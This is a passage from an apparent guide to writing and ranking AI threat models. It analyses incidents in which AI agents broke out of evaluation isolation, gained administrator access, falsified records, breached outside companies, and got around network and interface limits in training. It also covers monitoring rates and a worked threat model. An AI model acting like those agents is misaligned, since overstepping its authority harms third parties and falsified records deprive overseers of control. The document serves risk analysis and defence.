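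METR's findings can't rule out a hidden goal. The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The researchers also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts. They noticed no lying but weren't confident they would have caught it. A model that concealed its aims well might leave no sign of them in its reasoning.

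The incident is much better evidence of what a model with a hidden goal could do than of whether such a model exists. Agents that should have been isolated communicated for days, obtained administrator access inside their own developer's systems and learned to falsify some of their records. OpenAI took weeks to recognise the significance of the early signs. An analyst should therefore raise the estimated probability of the later steps in a hidden-goal pathway, but leave the estimate for the first step, that a model has such a goal, roughly unchanged.

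### Tests that went wrong and ordinary use

Other developers had similar incidents in 2026. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. Models from Meta and Google were involved in incidents during tests by Irregular. Another case that year concerned the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI said that the incidents involving Irregular and AISI were separate from the Hugging Face attack, so they count as separate evidence.

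The Anthropic and OpenAI cases look alike, but Anthropic's Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation, whereas many of OpenAI's agents wrote that Hugging Face was a real company and outside their task. Clearer signs of what is real might help somewhat in the Anthropic case but not in the OpenAI case, because those agents already knew the company was real.

OpenAI has since reviewed its models' activity more widely. CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* reports that the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents and was searching roughly 50 petabytes of data. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that the count covers notices sent by 26 September. The Hugging Face incident was still the most severe case OpenAI had found.

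It would be wrong to record the notices as "more than 100 breaches" in the evidence field, because a notice doesn't necessarily mean a break-in. OpenAI says that in some cases models used internet access in unintended ways or did not have ideal restrictions. The number of notices does show that the July incident wasn't the only time OpenAI's agents went outside their limits, and it may rise because OpenAI expected the review to take months.

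METR's broader list of incidents includes 44 cases involving the agents of large AI developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents went against what their users wanted, some escaped from a test environment, and others made up results. Because these events are quite different, an analyst should sort them by type before counting them.

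The first thing to record about any case, including the Medicare one, is whether the agent was taking a test or doing somebody's work. In tests of cyber ability, models are told to attack something and usually run with fewer safeguards, so unauthorised attacks are probably far more common in these tests than in office work. The agent that deleted computing jobs on Anthropic's cluster was doing ordinary work for an employee. Nobody had told it to attack anything, and the damage was much smaller.

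Even a low rate of unauthorised action can matter in ordinary use because agents carry out so many tasks. If an agent with all its safeguards in place oversteps its authority once in 100,000 tasks, a company that gives its agents 2,000 tasks a day should expect an incident about every 50 days. Nobody has published a reliable rate for office work, and one would be more useful to most companies than another account of a test that went wrong.

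### How often it happens in AISI's tests

AISI's results come closest to a measured rate of unauthorised action. In the tests that contributed to Anthropic's higher risk rating, models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets in ten of 122 runs. If the runs are independent, ten in 122 is compatible with a true rate of about 4 to 15 percent. The models ran without their usual safeguards, so this rate doesn't apply to a product that has them.

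AISI later tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in full simulation, so no outside party could be harmed, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. Without being asked, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) against targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent.

Astra's rate is more than four times as high, probably in part because it is much better at hacking. The figures count only completed attacks, so they don't measure how inclined each model is to overstep. A model that tries and fails scores the same as one that never tries. An entry should give the share of runs in which the model attempted something outside its task as well as the share in which it succeeded, because containment can reduce successes but training has to reduce attempts.

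The simulation avoids the main fault of the earlier tests, which put real organisations at risk. However, a model that recognises a simulation may attack more freely than it would on the real internet. The Hugging Face incident shows that recognising a real target doesn't always stop a model, but one incident isn't enough to estimate how much to adjust the simulation's results.

### A failure of containment or of alignment

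People can reasonably draw two different lessons from the incident. One is that OpenAI put dangerous software in a weak container. On this view, the agents did roughly what a cyber test encourages, and ordinary security practice should have kept the consequences inside the laboratory.

A lot of evidence supports this. Agents that were supposed to be isolated shared an internal service with its own internet access, and until July many of them used the same credentials for it. Staff saw an attack in progress in June and let the test continue. OpenAI also found that using the instructions and software setup of its products could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. It adds that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But OpenAI has used what it learned from this incident to improve its monitoring,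 so that result probably makes the monitors look better than they are.

Installing every available update, though an ordinary security practice, would not have stopped the agents, because they used flaws that nobody knew about. The more relevant ordinary practice is to assume that any single barrier will fail and to put an independent one behind it, which is also the lesson OpenAI draws. Stopping the tests after the June alert until somebody understood the agents' behaviour might also have been enough, and would have required no new technology.

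The incident also showed that the models were misaligned, acting against the intentions of the people who built and used them. A better container would only have hidden this. The behaviour predates the July evaluation and wasn't limited to hacking tasks. In early May, an agent filling in a spreadsheet couldn't open some linked files and tried to get around its network restrictions. In another training task, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but its interface didn't allow this. The agent gained control of its environment and changed the time anyway, and the training process rewarded it.

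OpenAI's later review found that this kind of probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. If training rewards a model for getting around limits, stronger isolation protects outsiders during the test but doesn't make the model less likely to try. The danger returns when a customer gives that model, or a successor trained similarly, a browser and passwords.

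The misalignment interpretation also has weaknesses. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, very long runs and messages from other agents. The research model was designed to be unusually persistent. The hundredfold reduction also suggests that any misaligned tendency depended strongly on the models' instructions. But GPT-5.6 Sol agents also broke into a Hugging Face server and copied private data, which makes it hard to dismiss the behaviour as a quirk of one prototype.

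OpenAI itself accepts both lessons, and they don't conflict. A threat model needs a separate entry for each, because each involves stopping the pathway at a different point.

If the incident is read as a containment failure, the threat model needs an entry on testing and internal use. The entry starts with a capable model with reduced safeguards, and its bottleneck is isolation. The evidence should come from people or agents who try to break out of the sandbox, and from a count of every service the sandbox shares with anything else. The safeguards should include a rule for when to stop. OpenAI, for example, now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

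If the incident is read as misalignment, the threat model needs an entry for the model in ordinary use, with the credentials its work requires. The bottleneck is whether the model stops when it can't continue without exceeding its authority. Isolation can't do much, since the company bought the agent to act on other systems. The safeguards are a permitted way for the agent to give up on a task, human approval before it uses any credential it wasn't given, and monitoring of its actions and, where the developer allows it, its reasoning.

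A company that only buys access to a model can usually leave the first entry to the developer, but it needs the second. It can gather evidence for the second entry on a test copy of its own systems. Staff would give the agent tasks that can't be completed with its permissions, leave a harmless fake password where the agent will find it, and count how often the agent stops to ask and how often it logs in with the password. They should repeat the test with the longest tasks the company allows, because OpenAI's agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked.

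## Estimating and ranking pathways

Counts from a test like that, such as two forbidden logins in fifty tasks, give an analyst a probability for one step of a pathway. To decide which pathways deserve attention first, the analyst also needs to know how often each one starts and how much damage it does. The basic formula multiplies these together:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ × severity

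| Term | Meaning | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | How often the pathway starts in a year: people who try, planted texts that an agent reads, or tasks in which an agent gets stuck | Incident reports, banned accounts, the company's own logs |
| Step probabilities (*p*) | The chance of getting through each step, for those who reach it | Trials with people, simulated networks, red-teaming, expert judgement |
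| Severity | The average harm from one success, in money, lives or days of lost service | Past incidents, insurance claims, repair costs |

Step probabilities usually have the best evidence, because researchers can run experiments on them. One example is the laboratory trial of novices. Another is the human uplift study for cyberattack that *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports. Evidence on attempts is often the weakest, since attackers don't publish how often they try and fail.

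The table below applies the formula to an invented pathway with four steps.

| Situation | Attempts | Step probabilities | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 100 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Model with tools | 200 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.2, 0.5 | 6 |
| Safeguard stops 90% of attempts, and those people give up | 20 | As with tools | 0.6 |
| The same safeguard, but those people carry on unaided | 20 with the model, 180 without | As with tools for 20, as without for 180 | 1.5 |

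The model doubles the attempts, triples the second probability and doubles the third, so successes rise twelvefold. If each success costs $2 million, the expected annual harm rises from $1 million to $12 million.

The value of the safeguard depends on what people do after it stops them. If they all continue unaided, there are still three times as many successes as without the model, because the model attracted 100 extra attempts. If those newcomers give up and only the original attackers continue, there are 90 unaided attempts and about 1.05 successes in total. Developers can rarely see what a blocked user does next, so an entry should give the range of 0.6 to 1.5 successes.

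### What breaks the formula

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one applies to the attackers who passed the earlier steps. Using the average for all attackers gives too low an estimate when the same people tend to pass every step. Suppose one attacker in ten is skilled and passes each of two steps 90 percent of the time, while the rest pass each step 10 percent of the time. The average is 18 percent at each step, and multiplying gives about 3 percent. The true success rate is 9 percent, because half of those who reach the second step are skilled. Safeguards can also fail together, since two filters built on the same model may miss the same attack.

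Attackers may also have more than one route. If the third step in the example has an independent alternative that works 30 percent of the time, the chance that at least one route works is 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.44. The number of successes rises from 6 to about 13, and a safeguard on the original route reduces risk much less than the entry suggests.

An attack that becomes profitable attracts more attackers, so the number of attempts depends partly on the other terms in the estimate. Attackers who meet a good defence may also move to a company with a weaker one, which lowers the first company's risk but not the total risk.

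Reporting only the $12 million estimate of annual harm also makes a set of guesses look like a measurement. If the number of attempts, the third probability and the severity could each be half or double the stated value, the annual harm could be anywhere from $1.5 million to $96 million.

### SaferAI's models of cyber misuse

Few people have published a calculation like this in full. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, describes only a few publications as the field's methodological foundation. Some of the main ones come from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method from a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), to nine kinds of cyberattack.

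They combined types of attacker, target and method, then dropped combinations that were unrealistic or nearly the same. The nine scenarios are:

- invoice fraud by an amateur who starts with phishing
- data theft with purchased passwords
- theft of passwords for resale
- attacks that overload a service
- ransomware against a small company, and against a large one
- sabotage of a small infrastructure operator, and of a large one
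- espionage by a leading state

Each model estimates annual damage in dollars. It splits attempts into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes, which separates new attackers from existing attackers making more attempts. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' tactics.

The small-company ransomware scenario shows how to calculate the baseline risk without AI. Ten criminal groups each make 200 attacks a year. Each uncertain step has a 50 to 90 percent chance of success, but an attacker must pass nine of them, so only 6.4 percent of attacks succeed. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery. The expected loss is therefore 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

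Murray and colleagues checked this against outside figures. Their numbers imply ransom income of about $210,000 a year per gang member before costs. If everyone in the trade earned the same, ransoms would total about $600 million, compared with an industry estimate of $813 million for 2024. The check is rough, but it would catch a hundredfold error, and it takes little enough work to include in a short threat model.

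### From a benchmark score to a probability

A benchmark score doesn't give the probability that an attack will succeed, so SaferAI asked experts to estimate it from benchmark results. It used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. SaferAI ranked the tasks by difficulty, then asked how likely an attacker would be to pass a given step with an AI that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty.

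Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for the small-company ransomware scenario. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They discussed their answers and then estimated again. According to SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, this one study cost $10,000 and took eight weeks.

For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI got its estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played five invented specialists. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each estimate, then drew random values from the distributions many times. This technique, Monte Carlo simulation, produces a range of possible annual losses instead of one figure.

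SaferAI also ran the simulated experts on the small-company scenario, and the table gives some of their estimates. Each cell shows the most likely value, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets where the paper gives them.

| Factor | No AI | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting in | 60% (25–90) | 66% (18–93) | 77% (25–92) |
| Running code | 50% (20–90) | 61% (10–92) | 60% (23–90) |
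| Gaining higher privileges | 70% (25–90) | 76% (18–95) | 82% (26–95) |
| Moving through the network | 65% (50–80) | 70% (45–86) | 71% (46–89) |
| Number of groups | 10 | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Recovery cost, $ million | 0.65 (0.3–1.5) | 0.70 (0.28–1.84) | 0.76 (0.38–1.53) |

Multiplying the most likely values for all nine steps gives a success rate of about 11 percent with late-2025 AI and 14 percent with AI that solves both benchmarks. This calculation is a shortcut, not SaferAI's own result, but it shows how several small gains can roughly double the chance of success. AISI's later tests suggest that today's models are closer to the last column than to the middle one.

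The uncertainty is much larger than the gains. The range for the number of groups using late-2025 AI spans a factor of about fifteen. The human experts expected much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. Their step probabilities were within 6 percent of each other on average. They disagreed mainly about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage, where the simulated estimates were up to 70 percent lower.

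### What the nine models showed

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 increased the estimated risk, most of all for phishing. Murray and colleagues divided each increase among its causes using Shapley values, a method of sharing credit. When the risk estimate is a product of several factors, this reduces to comparing the logarithms of the factors' increases. In the invented example above, the second step accounts for ln 3 / ln 12, or 44 percent, of the twelvefold increase, and the two doublings account for 28 percent each. SaferAI found no single factor that dominated in every scenario, so a company that looks only at step probabilities could miss much of the change.

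Bottlenecks also moved in the human experts' estimates. They estimated that ransomware groups without AI have more trouble gaining higher privileges than moving through the network, but that moving through the network becomes harder than gaining privileges with late-2025 AI. An analyst should therefore recheck the "bottleneck" field whenever a stronger model arrives.

The estimated risk fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. Part of the fall also comes from the method, because the experts often gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which removed some of the high values and lowered the average. The espionage result is hard to reconcile with GTG-1002, which used Claude for most of its tactical work that autumn, although that group may not have matched the elite attacker in the scenario.

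Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They assumed that attackers had full access to the AI's dangerous abilities and that defences stayed the same. SaferAI also hasn't yet compared the models with real incidents. For now, the work is most useful for finding the estimates on which experts disagree.

A commenter on SaferAI's post doubts that the decomposition makes the estimates more accurate. The commenter thinks experts would estimate annual damage better if they read a description of the AI and estimated the total directly, partly because benchmark scores leave out much of what matters. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* comes closer to this approach. It asked experts what would happen if a particular AI capability for making worms (programs that spread by themselves) became widely available. In that scenario, their median probability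 of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold. The sample was small and the estimates were very uncertain.

The commenter may be right about accuracy, but a bare total gives a reviewer little to check, which is why the commenter also wants experts to explain their predictions. A company can ask for both a direct total and a breakdown with little extra effort. If the direct total differs from the product of the terms in the breakdown by more than a factor of ten, someone should find out which term causes the gap.

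### Probabilistic risk assessment and STPA

SaferAI borrowed its approach from probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers trace the sequences of events that could cause an accident and estimate their probabilities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first systematic study of this kind for reactors in 1975. It drew heavy criticism, and the Commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators worried about. The Three Mile Island accident developed from seemingly minor events like these. SaferAI takes this as evidence that imperfect estimates can still be useful.

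*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes the limits of the comparison with reactors. Engineers can combine the failure rates of generators and transformers, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also fail in a way that nobody listed. Assessors using the paper's method therefore estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and look for missing hazards by working through the system's abilities, knowledge and access. SaferAI's method gives more detail about a few attacks, but broad bands are more practical for a short document that covers several harm domains.

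Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) uses no probabilities. The analyst lists the losses to avoid, maps who or what controls each part of the system, looks for control actions that could be unsafe, and works out how each could happen. An action can be unsafe in four ways: the controller fails to take it, takes it when it does harm, takes it at the wrong time, or continues it for the wrong length of time.

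*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied this to an agent that does research inside an AI company and might leak its code. One control action is shutting the agent down. Staff could fail to do it during a leak, do it when there was no leak, do it too late, or keep the agent off for too long. OpenAI's June alert is an example of the first failure, because staff let the evaluation continue even though the monitoring tool worked. An analyst who looked only for broken components could have missed this.

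Mylius also listed an agent that stores notes in local files so that they survive a memory reset. Ten months later, OpenAI's agents regained administrator access using material left by earlier agents. This is a fairly impressive match, though a long list of hazards will produce some matches by luck. Mylius also cites a Google pilot on service reliability, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects behind at least four major incidents. STPA can't rank the pathways it finds, so it works best for filling in missing ones before anyone estimates them.

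### How Anthropic divides misalignment risk

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report breaks misalignment risk into parts without putting a number on each. It separates misalignment that arises naturally from misalignment that someone deliberately builds in, and harm through the report's eight pathways from harm by any other route. It then divides the natural misalignment that could cause harm through those pathways into three kinds, and considers how likely each is, how much harm it could do and whether safeguards would stop it.

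- **Known misalignment.** Anthropic has seen examples, so it certainly exists. Anthropic expects little catastrophic harm from it and thinks safeguards would probably stop that harm.
- **Unknown, severe and present in most situations.** Anthropic considers this very unlikely. It is only somewhat confident that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if it did exist.
- **Unknown, severe and present only in particular situations.** Anthropic expects little harm, partly because current models would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe.

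This shows where Anthropic is least confident more clearly than a single rating would. But much of the argument rests on one claim, that models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic uses it to argue both that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely and that staff would catch harmful attempts. If the claim is false, severe hidden misalignment and missed attempts both become more likely, so multiplying the two original low probabilities would greatly understate the risk. An analyst who copies the scheme should write down the shared assumption and estimate the total risk again with that assumption false.

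### Numbers or words

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk as "very low, but not fully negligible". That wording fairly reflects how little anyone can measure, but readers can't calculate with it. If a new safeguard stops 90 percent of attempts, nobody knows which words should replace "very low". When Anthropic changed its misalignment rating to "low" in August, outsiders couldn't tell whether the estimated risk had doubled or risen a hundredfold. ai.rud.is points out that the ratings for two of the four threats rose that month and neither went above "low", so a large part of the scale is unused.

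Numerical estimates can seem more certain than they are, because people quote them without their ranges. A guess of 3 percent can be presented to a board as fact, which may discourage people from asking where it came from. There are no incidents to count for a hidden long-term goal, so a precise probability would have little basis.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes semi-quantitative estimation, which attaches numbers to verbal ratings. A company could define a "low" likelihood of a stated harm as between one in 1,000 and one in 100 per year, and "very low" as anything less. This is better than either words or exact figures alone, as long as the company keeps the definitions the same from one version to the next.

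### A ranking rule for a short document

A short threat model can rank its pathways in four steps:

1. Estimate a low and a high value for successes per year, with the safeguards that are actually running, and multiply each by the harm from one success.
2. Sort the pathways by the high values.
3. Treat pathways within a factor of ten as tied. Among these, put irreversible harms first, then the pathways with the fewest steps.
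4. Repeat the estimate with the most important safeguard switched off. If the harm rises more than tenfold, test that safeguard before relying on the ranking.

Sorting by the high values makes sense because they dominate the average. If the true harm is equally likely to be $100,000 or $10 million, the average is about $5 million. When pathways tie, shorter ones go first because tests of a model's behaviour provide less evidence about them. Anthropic (2025) found in its pilot report that its evidence was strongly reassuring about pathways that need long, reliable execution, but less so about one-off actions.

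The rule gives this order for three invented pathways:

| Rank | Pathway | Successes a year | Harm from one | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hijacked agent leaks customer records | 0.02–0.2 | $5 million | $100,000–1 million |
| 2 | Agent deletes a live database | 0.01–0.3 | $3 million | $30,000–900,000 |
| 3 | Agent pays a doctored invoice | 1–5 | $10,000 | $10,000–50,000 |

The leak and the deletion are tied, but the leak ranks first because a backup can restore a deleted database, while nobody can take back records that a thief has copied. Sorting by frequency would have put the invoices at the top.

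Pathways that could kill people need a separate list, sorted by expected deaths. Otherwise an analyst can rank a catastrophe below routine fraud by guessing a probability of one in a million instead of one in ten thousand, when there is no evidence to choose between them. If nobody has tested a step and there is no other evidence about it, the high estimate of its probability should be 1.

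## A complete concise threat model, written step by step

The eight fields and the ranking rule are enough to write a whole threat model. The example below is for M, an invented model that its developer is about to release to companies. The indented text and tables, from the scope to the rules for revision, are the threat model itself, which has fewer than 900 words. The ordinary paragraphs between them explain the choices.

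### Scope and assumptions

> This is version 1 of a threat model for M, an invented frontier model, and every judgement, number and test result in it is illustrative. The developer expects 1,000 companies to use M, which has a browser, code execution with outbound network access, and connectors that read and send mail, edit documents, answer tickets and prepare payments. Customers cannot attach other tools. The threat model covers harms that kill anyone or cost over $100,000, compared with what people could do without M on its release date. It assumes that attackers may be novices, criminals or skilled groups, and may use stolen accounts, but it excludes a state's attack on the developer itself. It also assumes that outsiders can plant text in anything M reads, that M sometimes follows that text, and that M sometimes goes beyond its task. Finally, it assumes three safeguards. Classifiers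 for biology and cyberattack run on every route to M, and staff check each route weekly. A gateway lets M's code contact only sites on a list that the developer checks, and the same limit applies to the browser once a session has read company data. A person approves every payment and every message to outsiders, often without reading it closely.

The scope lists what each connector can do because a service's name reveals little about this. OpenAI's guide to agent security notes that searching tickets, changing records and sending messages to outsiders carry different risks, even when one service offers all three. The ban on other tools is equally important because M's estimates would be far too low if customers could attach their own attack programs, as the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign did with Claude.

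A threshold of $100,000 is very low for a document about severe risks. The Frontier Model Forum cites Britain's National Risk Register, which calls an event catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. With the register's threshold, M's document would cover biological weapons and very few of the harms that the connectors make likely. In a proposal for regulating very large developers, Anthropic chose risks where the harm is severe, hard to reverse and plausibly within reach of AI soon. That scope would suit a law, but it would exclude an agent that deletes a backed-up database.

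An assumption belongs in the document if the conclusions depend on it, and that includes assumptions about which attackers the safeguards can't stop. In February Anthropic listed the attackers its protections against theft of model weights don't cover: state programmes that target the company, roughly ten other groups with similar resources, and sophisticated insiders.

Some evidence supports the assumption about careless approval. Anthropic's employees usually see a coding agent's unfamiliar commands before they run. The company found this review weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because nearly everything the reviewers see is harmless. Most users also approve code changes automatically. M's customers will see thousands of harmless drafts and payments, so the developer shouldn't count on them to read the dangerous one.

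### The four pathways

Each column in this table is one pathway. The rows in italics compare M as a plain chat model with M as released.

| Field | Biological weapon | Cyberattack | Data theft | Unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | Malicious user | Malicious user | Outside attacker | M itself |
| Starting point | Novice with an account | Skilled group with a stolen account | Stranger with an employee's address | Task M has no permitted way to finish |
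| Steps | Planning; acquisition; production; release | Choosing targets; mapping them; getting in; spreading; taking data | Planted email arrives; M obeys; M collects records; records leave | M gets stuck; finds a password; enters another firm's system; alters data |
| *Without tools* | Written advice | Advice that people carry out by hand | No pathway | No pathway |
| *With tools* | Faster research; same physical work | M works on many targets at once | One email can expose all an employee can read | M can act where nobody sent it |
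| Tools needed | Browser, code | Code, outbound network | Mail, documents, any way out | Browser or code, outbound network |
| Bottleneck | Production | Getting in | Records leaving | Entering the system |
| Evidence | 2025 trial of novices; nothing on M | Expert estimate; simulated networks | M obeyed 0.2% of planted emails; 2 of 100 test leaks got out | M used a fake password in 2 of 50 impossible tasks |
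| Safeguards | Classifiers (planning, production); purchase block (acquisition) | Account-wide monitoring (mapping); gateway (getting in) | Access limited to the task (collection); gateway, approval (leaving) | "Cannot finish" option (stuck); gateway (entry) |
| Remaining uncertainty | Whether newer models help more | How M fares against a live security team | Whether one text works on many customers | How often M gets stuck |

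Two of the four pathways don't exist without tools. A developer that only adjusted the numbers in its old threat model for a chat product would miss both. The biological column changes least, because tools let M search and calculate faster but don't let it handle a sample.

The table lists getting into a well-protected network as the bottleneck for cyberattack, which was a judgement call. Skilled labour was probably the scarce resource for the 2025 espionage group, but M supplies much of that, so getting in becomes the step most likely to fail.

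The last column covers only unauthorised actions that start when an agent gets stuck. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulated case studies in which agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud, and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. These agents don't seem to have run out of permitted options, so a test built around impossible tasks would probably miss what they did. A longer document would include a column for these actions.

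### Ranking

| List | Pathway | Successes a year | Harm from one | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Biological weapon | 0.00001–0.013 | 1,000 deaths | 0.01–13 deaths |
| Money, first | Data theft | 0.5–14 | $3 million | $1.5–42 million |
| Money, second | Cyberattack | 1–10 | $3 million | $3–30 million |
| Money, third | Unauthorised action | 2–55 | $200,000 | $0.4–11 million |

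> **Ranking.** The three money pathways tie, but data theft comes first because nobody can take back stolen records and it has fewer steps than a cyberattack. The high estimate for data theft would reach $600 million if the gateway failed, so the developer tests the gateway first.

The developer should keep the arithmetic behind each range, even though the short document has no room for it. For data theft, suppose attackers send M's customers 100,000 planted emails a year. M follows the instructions in 0.2 percent of them, so it is hijacked 200 times. In testing, 2 of 100 attempted leaks succeeded, which is consistent with a true rate of about 0.24 to 7 percent, so about 0.5 to 14 thefts would succeed each year.

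The estimate for unauthorised action works the same way. Suppose M gets stuck within reach of a usable outside password 400 times a year. M used the fake password in two of 50 tasks, which is compatible with a true rate of about 0.5 to 14 percent, or 2 to 55 intrusions a year.

For biological weapons, the high estimate assumes that M's release leads one extra person a year to try. That person has a 0.1 chance of getting past the classifiers and a 0.13 chance of completing production, the upper limit that the 2025 laboratory trial suggests for novices with AI. Nobody has tested the other steps for M, so each gets a probability of 1, and the product is 0.013. The low estimate multiplies 0.1 attempts a year by 0.01 for the classifiers and 0.01 for all the physical work.

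The cyberattack range is an expert's guess with no calculation behind it, and the evidence field should make that clear. The other ranges are too narrow because they vary only some of the inputs. For example, if attackers sent three times as many planted emails, the high estimate for data theft would be $126 million.

### A test for each bottleneck

| Bottleneck | Safeguard | Test | Release stops if |
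|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Classifiers | Specialists spend 200 hours seeking a jailbreak | One jailbreak works on most questions |
| Getting in | Gateway | M attacks a copied network outside its list | Any attack traffic gets out |
| Records leaving | Gateway, approval | 1,000 attempts to send out fake records | More than 5 succeed |
| Entering the system | "Cannot finish" option, gateway | 500 impossible tasks with a fake password in view | M logs in more than 5 times |

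Based on its early results, M isn't ready for release. Two leaks in 100 and two logins in 50 are each four times the permitted rate for that failure. These limits are illustrative. The developer should set its real ones before it runs the full tests, because it will be tempted to relax them once it knows the results.

The testers need the same advantages as the people they stand in for. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) quotes the EU code's requirement that evaluations match the abilities of likely misusers and the expected use of the model. For M, the biology specialists should therefore have the browser, code execution, and as many retries as a patient attacker would make.

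Each test should count attempts as well as completed harm. OpenAI gives the example of a coding agent that reads planted text telling it to install an unapproved component and turn off a security test. If the agent can propose changes but not merge them, it may waste time on a harmful proposal, but nothing reaches the live product. A developer that counted only completed harm would record this as a success and miss that the model had followed the planted instructions.

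The monitoring entry in the cyberattack column should also include numbers. In February, one of Anthropic's internal monitors caught 91 percent of 187 staged attacks. In real use, it flagged roughly 10,000 items a week. A second model removed common false alarms, others summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. That may be a sensible use of the researcher's time, but readers of a threat model that lists only "monitoring" would probably assume much more human review. M's developer should record how many alerts it expects and how many a person will read.

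### What the document leaves out and when it expires

> This threat model excludes chemical weapons because a catastrophe would need many smaller attacks, nuclear and radiological weapons because materials are the main obstacle, and harmful manipulation because nobody has yet written a pathway to a severe harm. It also excludes the developer's own tests and internal use, which a separate document must cover, and losses under $100,000, which are left to customers' security reviews. The developer revises this document before it adds a tool, lets customers attach their own, or removes an approval. It also revises it within a week of an incident or near miss with M or a similar model, a failed test, or the discovery that a safeguard was off. Otherwise, it revises it every six months. The head of product owns the risks, and a head of safety with no product duties checks them.

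Without a stated reason, readers can't tell an exclusion from an oversight. A reason also lets them know when to object. If someone can describe a credible pathway from manipulation to a severe harm, the reason for excluding manipulation no longer holds, and the developer should add a column for it.

If M's developer had signed the EU code, it would have to cover manipulation in its European paperwork anyway. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the testing group FAR.AI, the speaker recommends the code's annexes for their lists of dangerous abilities, tendencies and kinds of access. Checking the draft against those lists is a quick way to find anything left out by accident.

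The events that force a revision mostly follow the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Its signatories must describe the foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting the risks would fail, and update their report if one of them occurs. Incidents and near misses count, even if they involve only a similar model. For their most capable models, signatories must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, and include a log of what changed and why. Such a log would have helped readers of Anthropic's two reports, who had to find a change in the wording of a threshold themselves.

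"Adds a tool" doesn't cover changes to existing tools. OpenAI warns that a connector that only reads data today may gain the ability to write after its vendor updates it. M's developer should keep any such new ability disabled until someone has reviewed it.

The division between the two heads also comes from the code, which keeps at least one senior person who monitors risk out of research and product work. A small company may not have two people for these roles, but the code lets smaller firms choose one manager to both support and monitor the work.

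### Rewriting a vague entry

The table shows how to rewrite "the model could help hackers", which could have been the entry in the cyberattack column. Nobody would disagree with that claim, and no test result could disprove it.

| Draft | What a tester still needs to know |
|---|---|
| M could help hackers. | Which hackers, and at what |
| M could help a skilled criminal group break into companies. | Which step M makes easier |
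| M could help a skilled group get into more companies by doing the work of finding a way in. | How many more, and compared with what |
| Three professional testers with M get into at least twice as many of 20 copied company networks in a week as three testers with every other tool on sale at M's release. | Only practical details |

The second and third drafts add the attacker and the stage, respectively. The Frontier Model Forum asks for both in a cyber scenario, along with the weaknesses the attacker exploits, the technique and the estimated damage. The copied networks determine which weaknesses are relevant, and the ranking provides the damage estimate. The last draft also adds a number and a baseline, which make the claim falsifiable.

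Suppose the developer hires ten teams to work with M and ten to work without it. The teams without M break into 40 networks in total, and the teams with M break into 44. The ratio is 1.1, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.7 to 1.7. This makes it very hard to defend the claim that M at least doubles the number of break-ins, so the developer can lower its estimate of ten break-ins a year.

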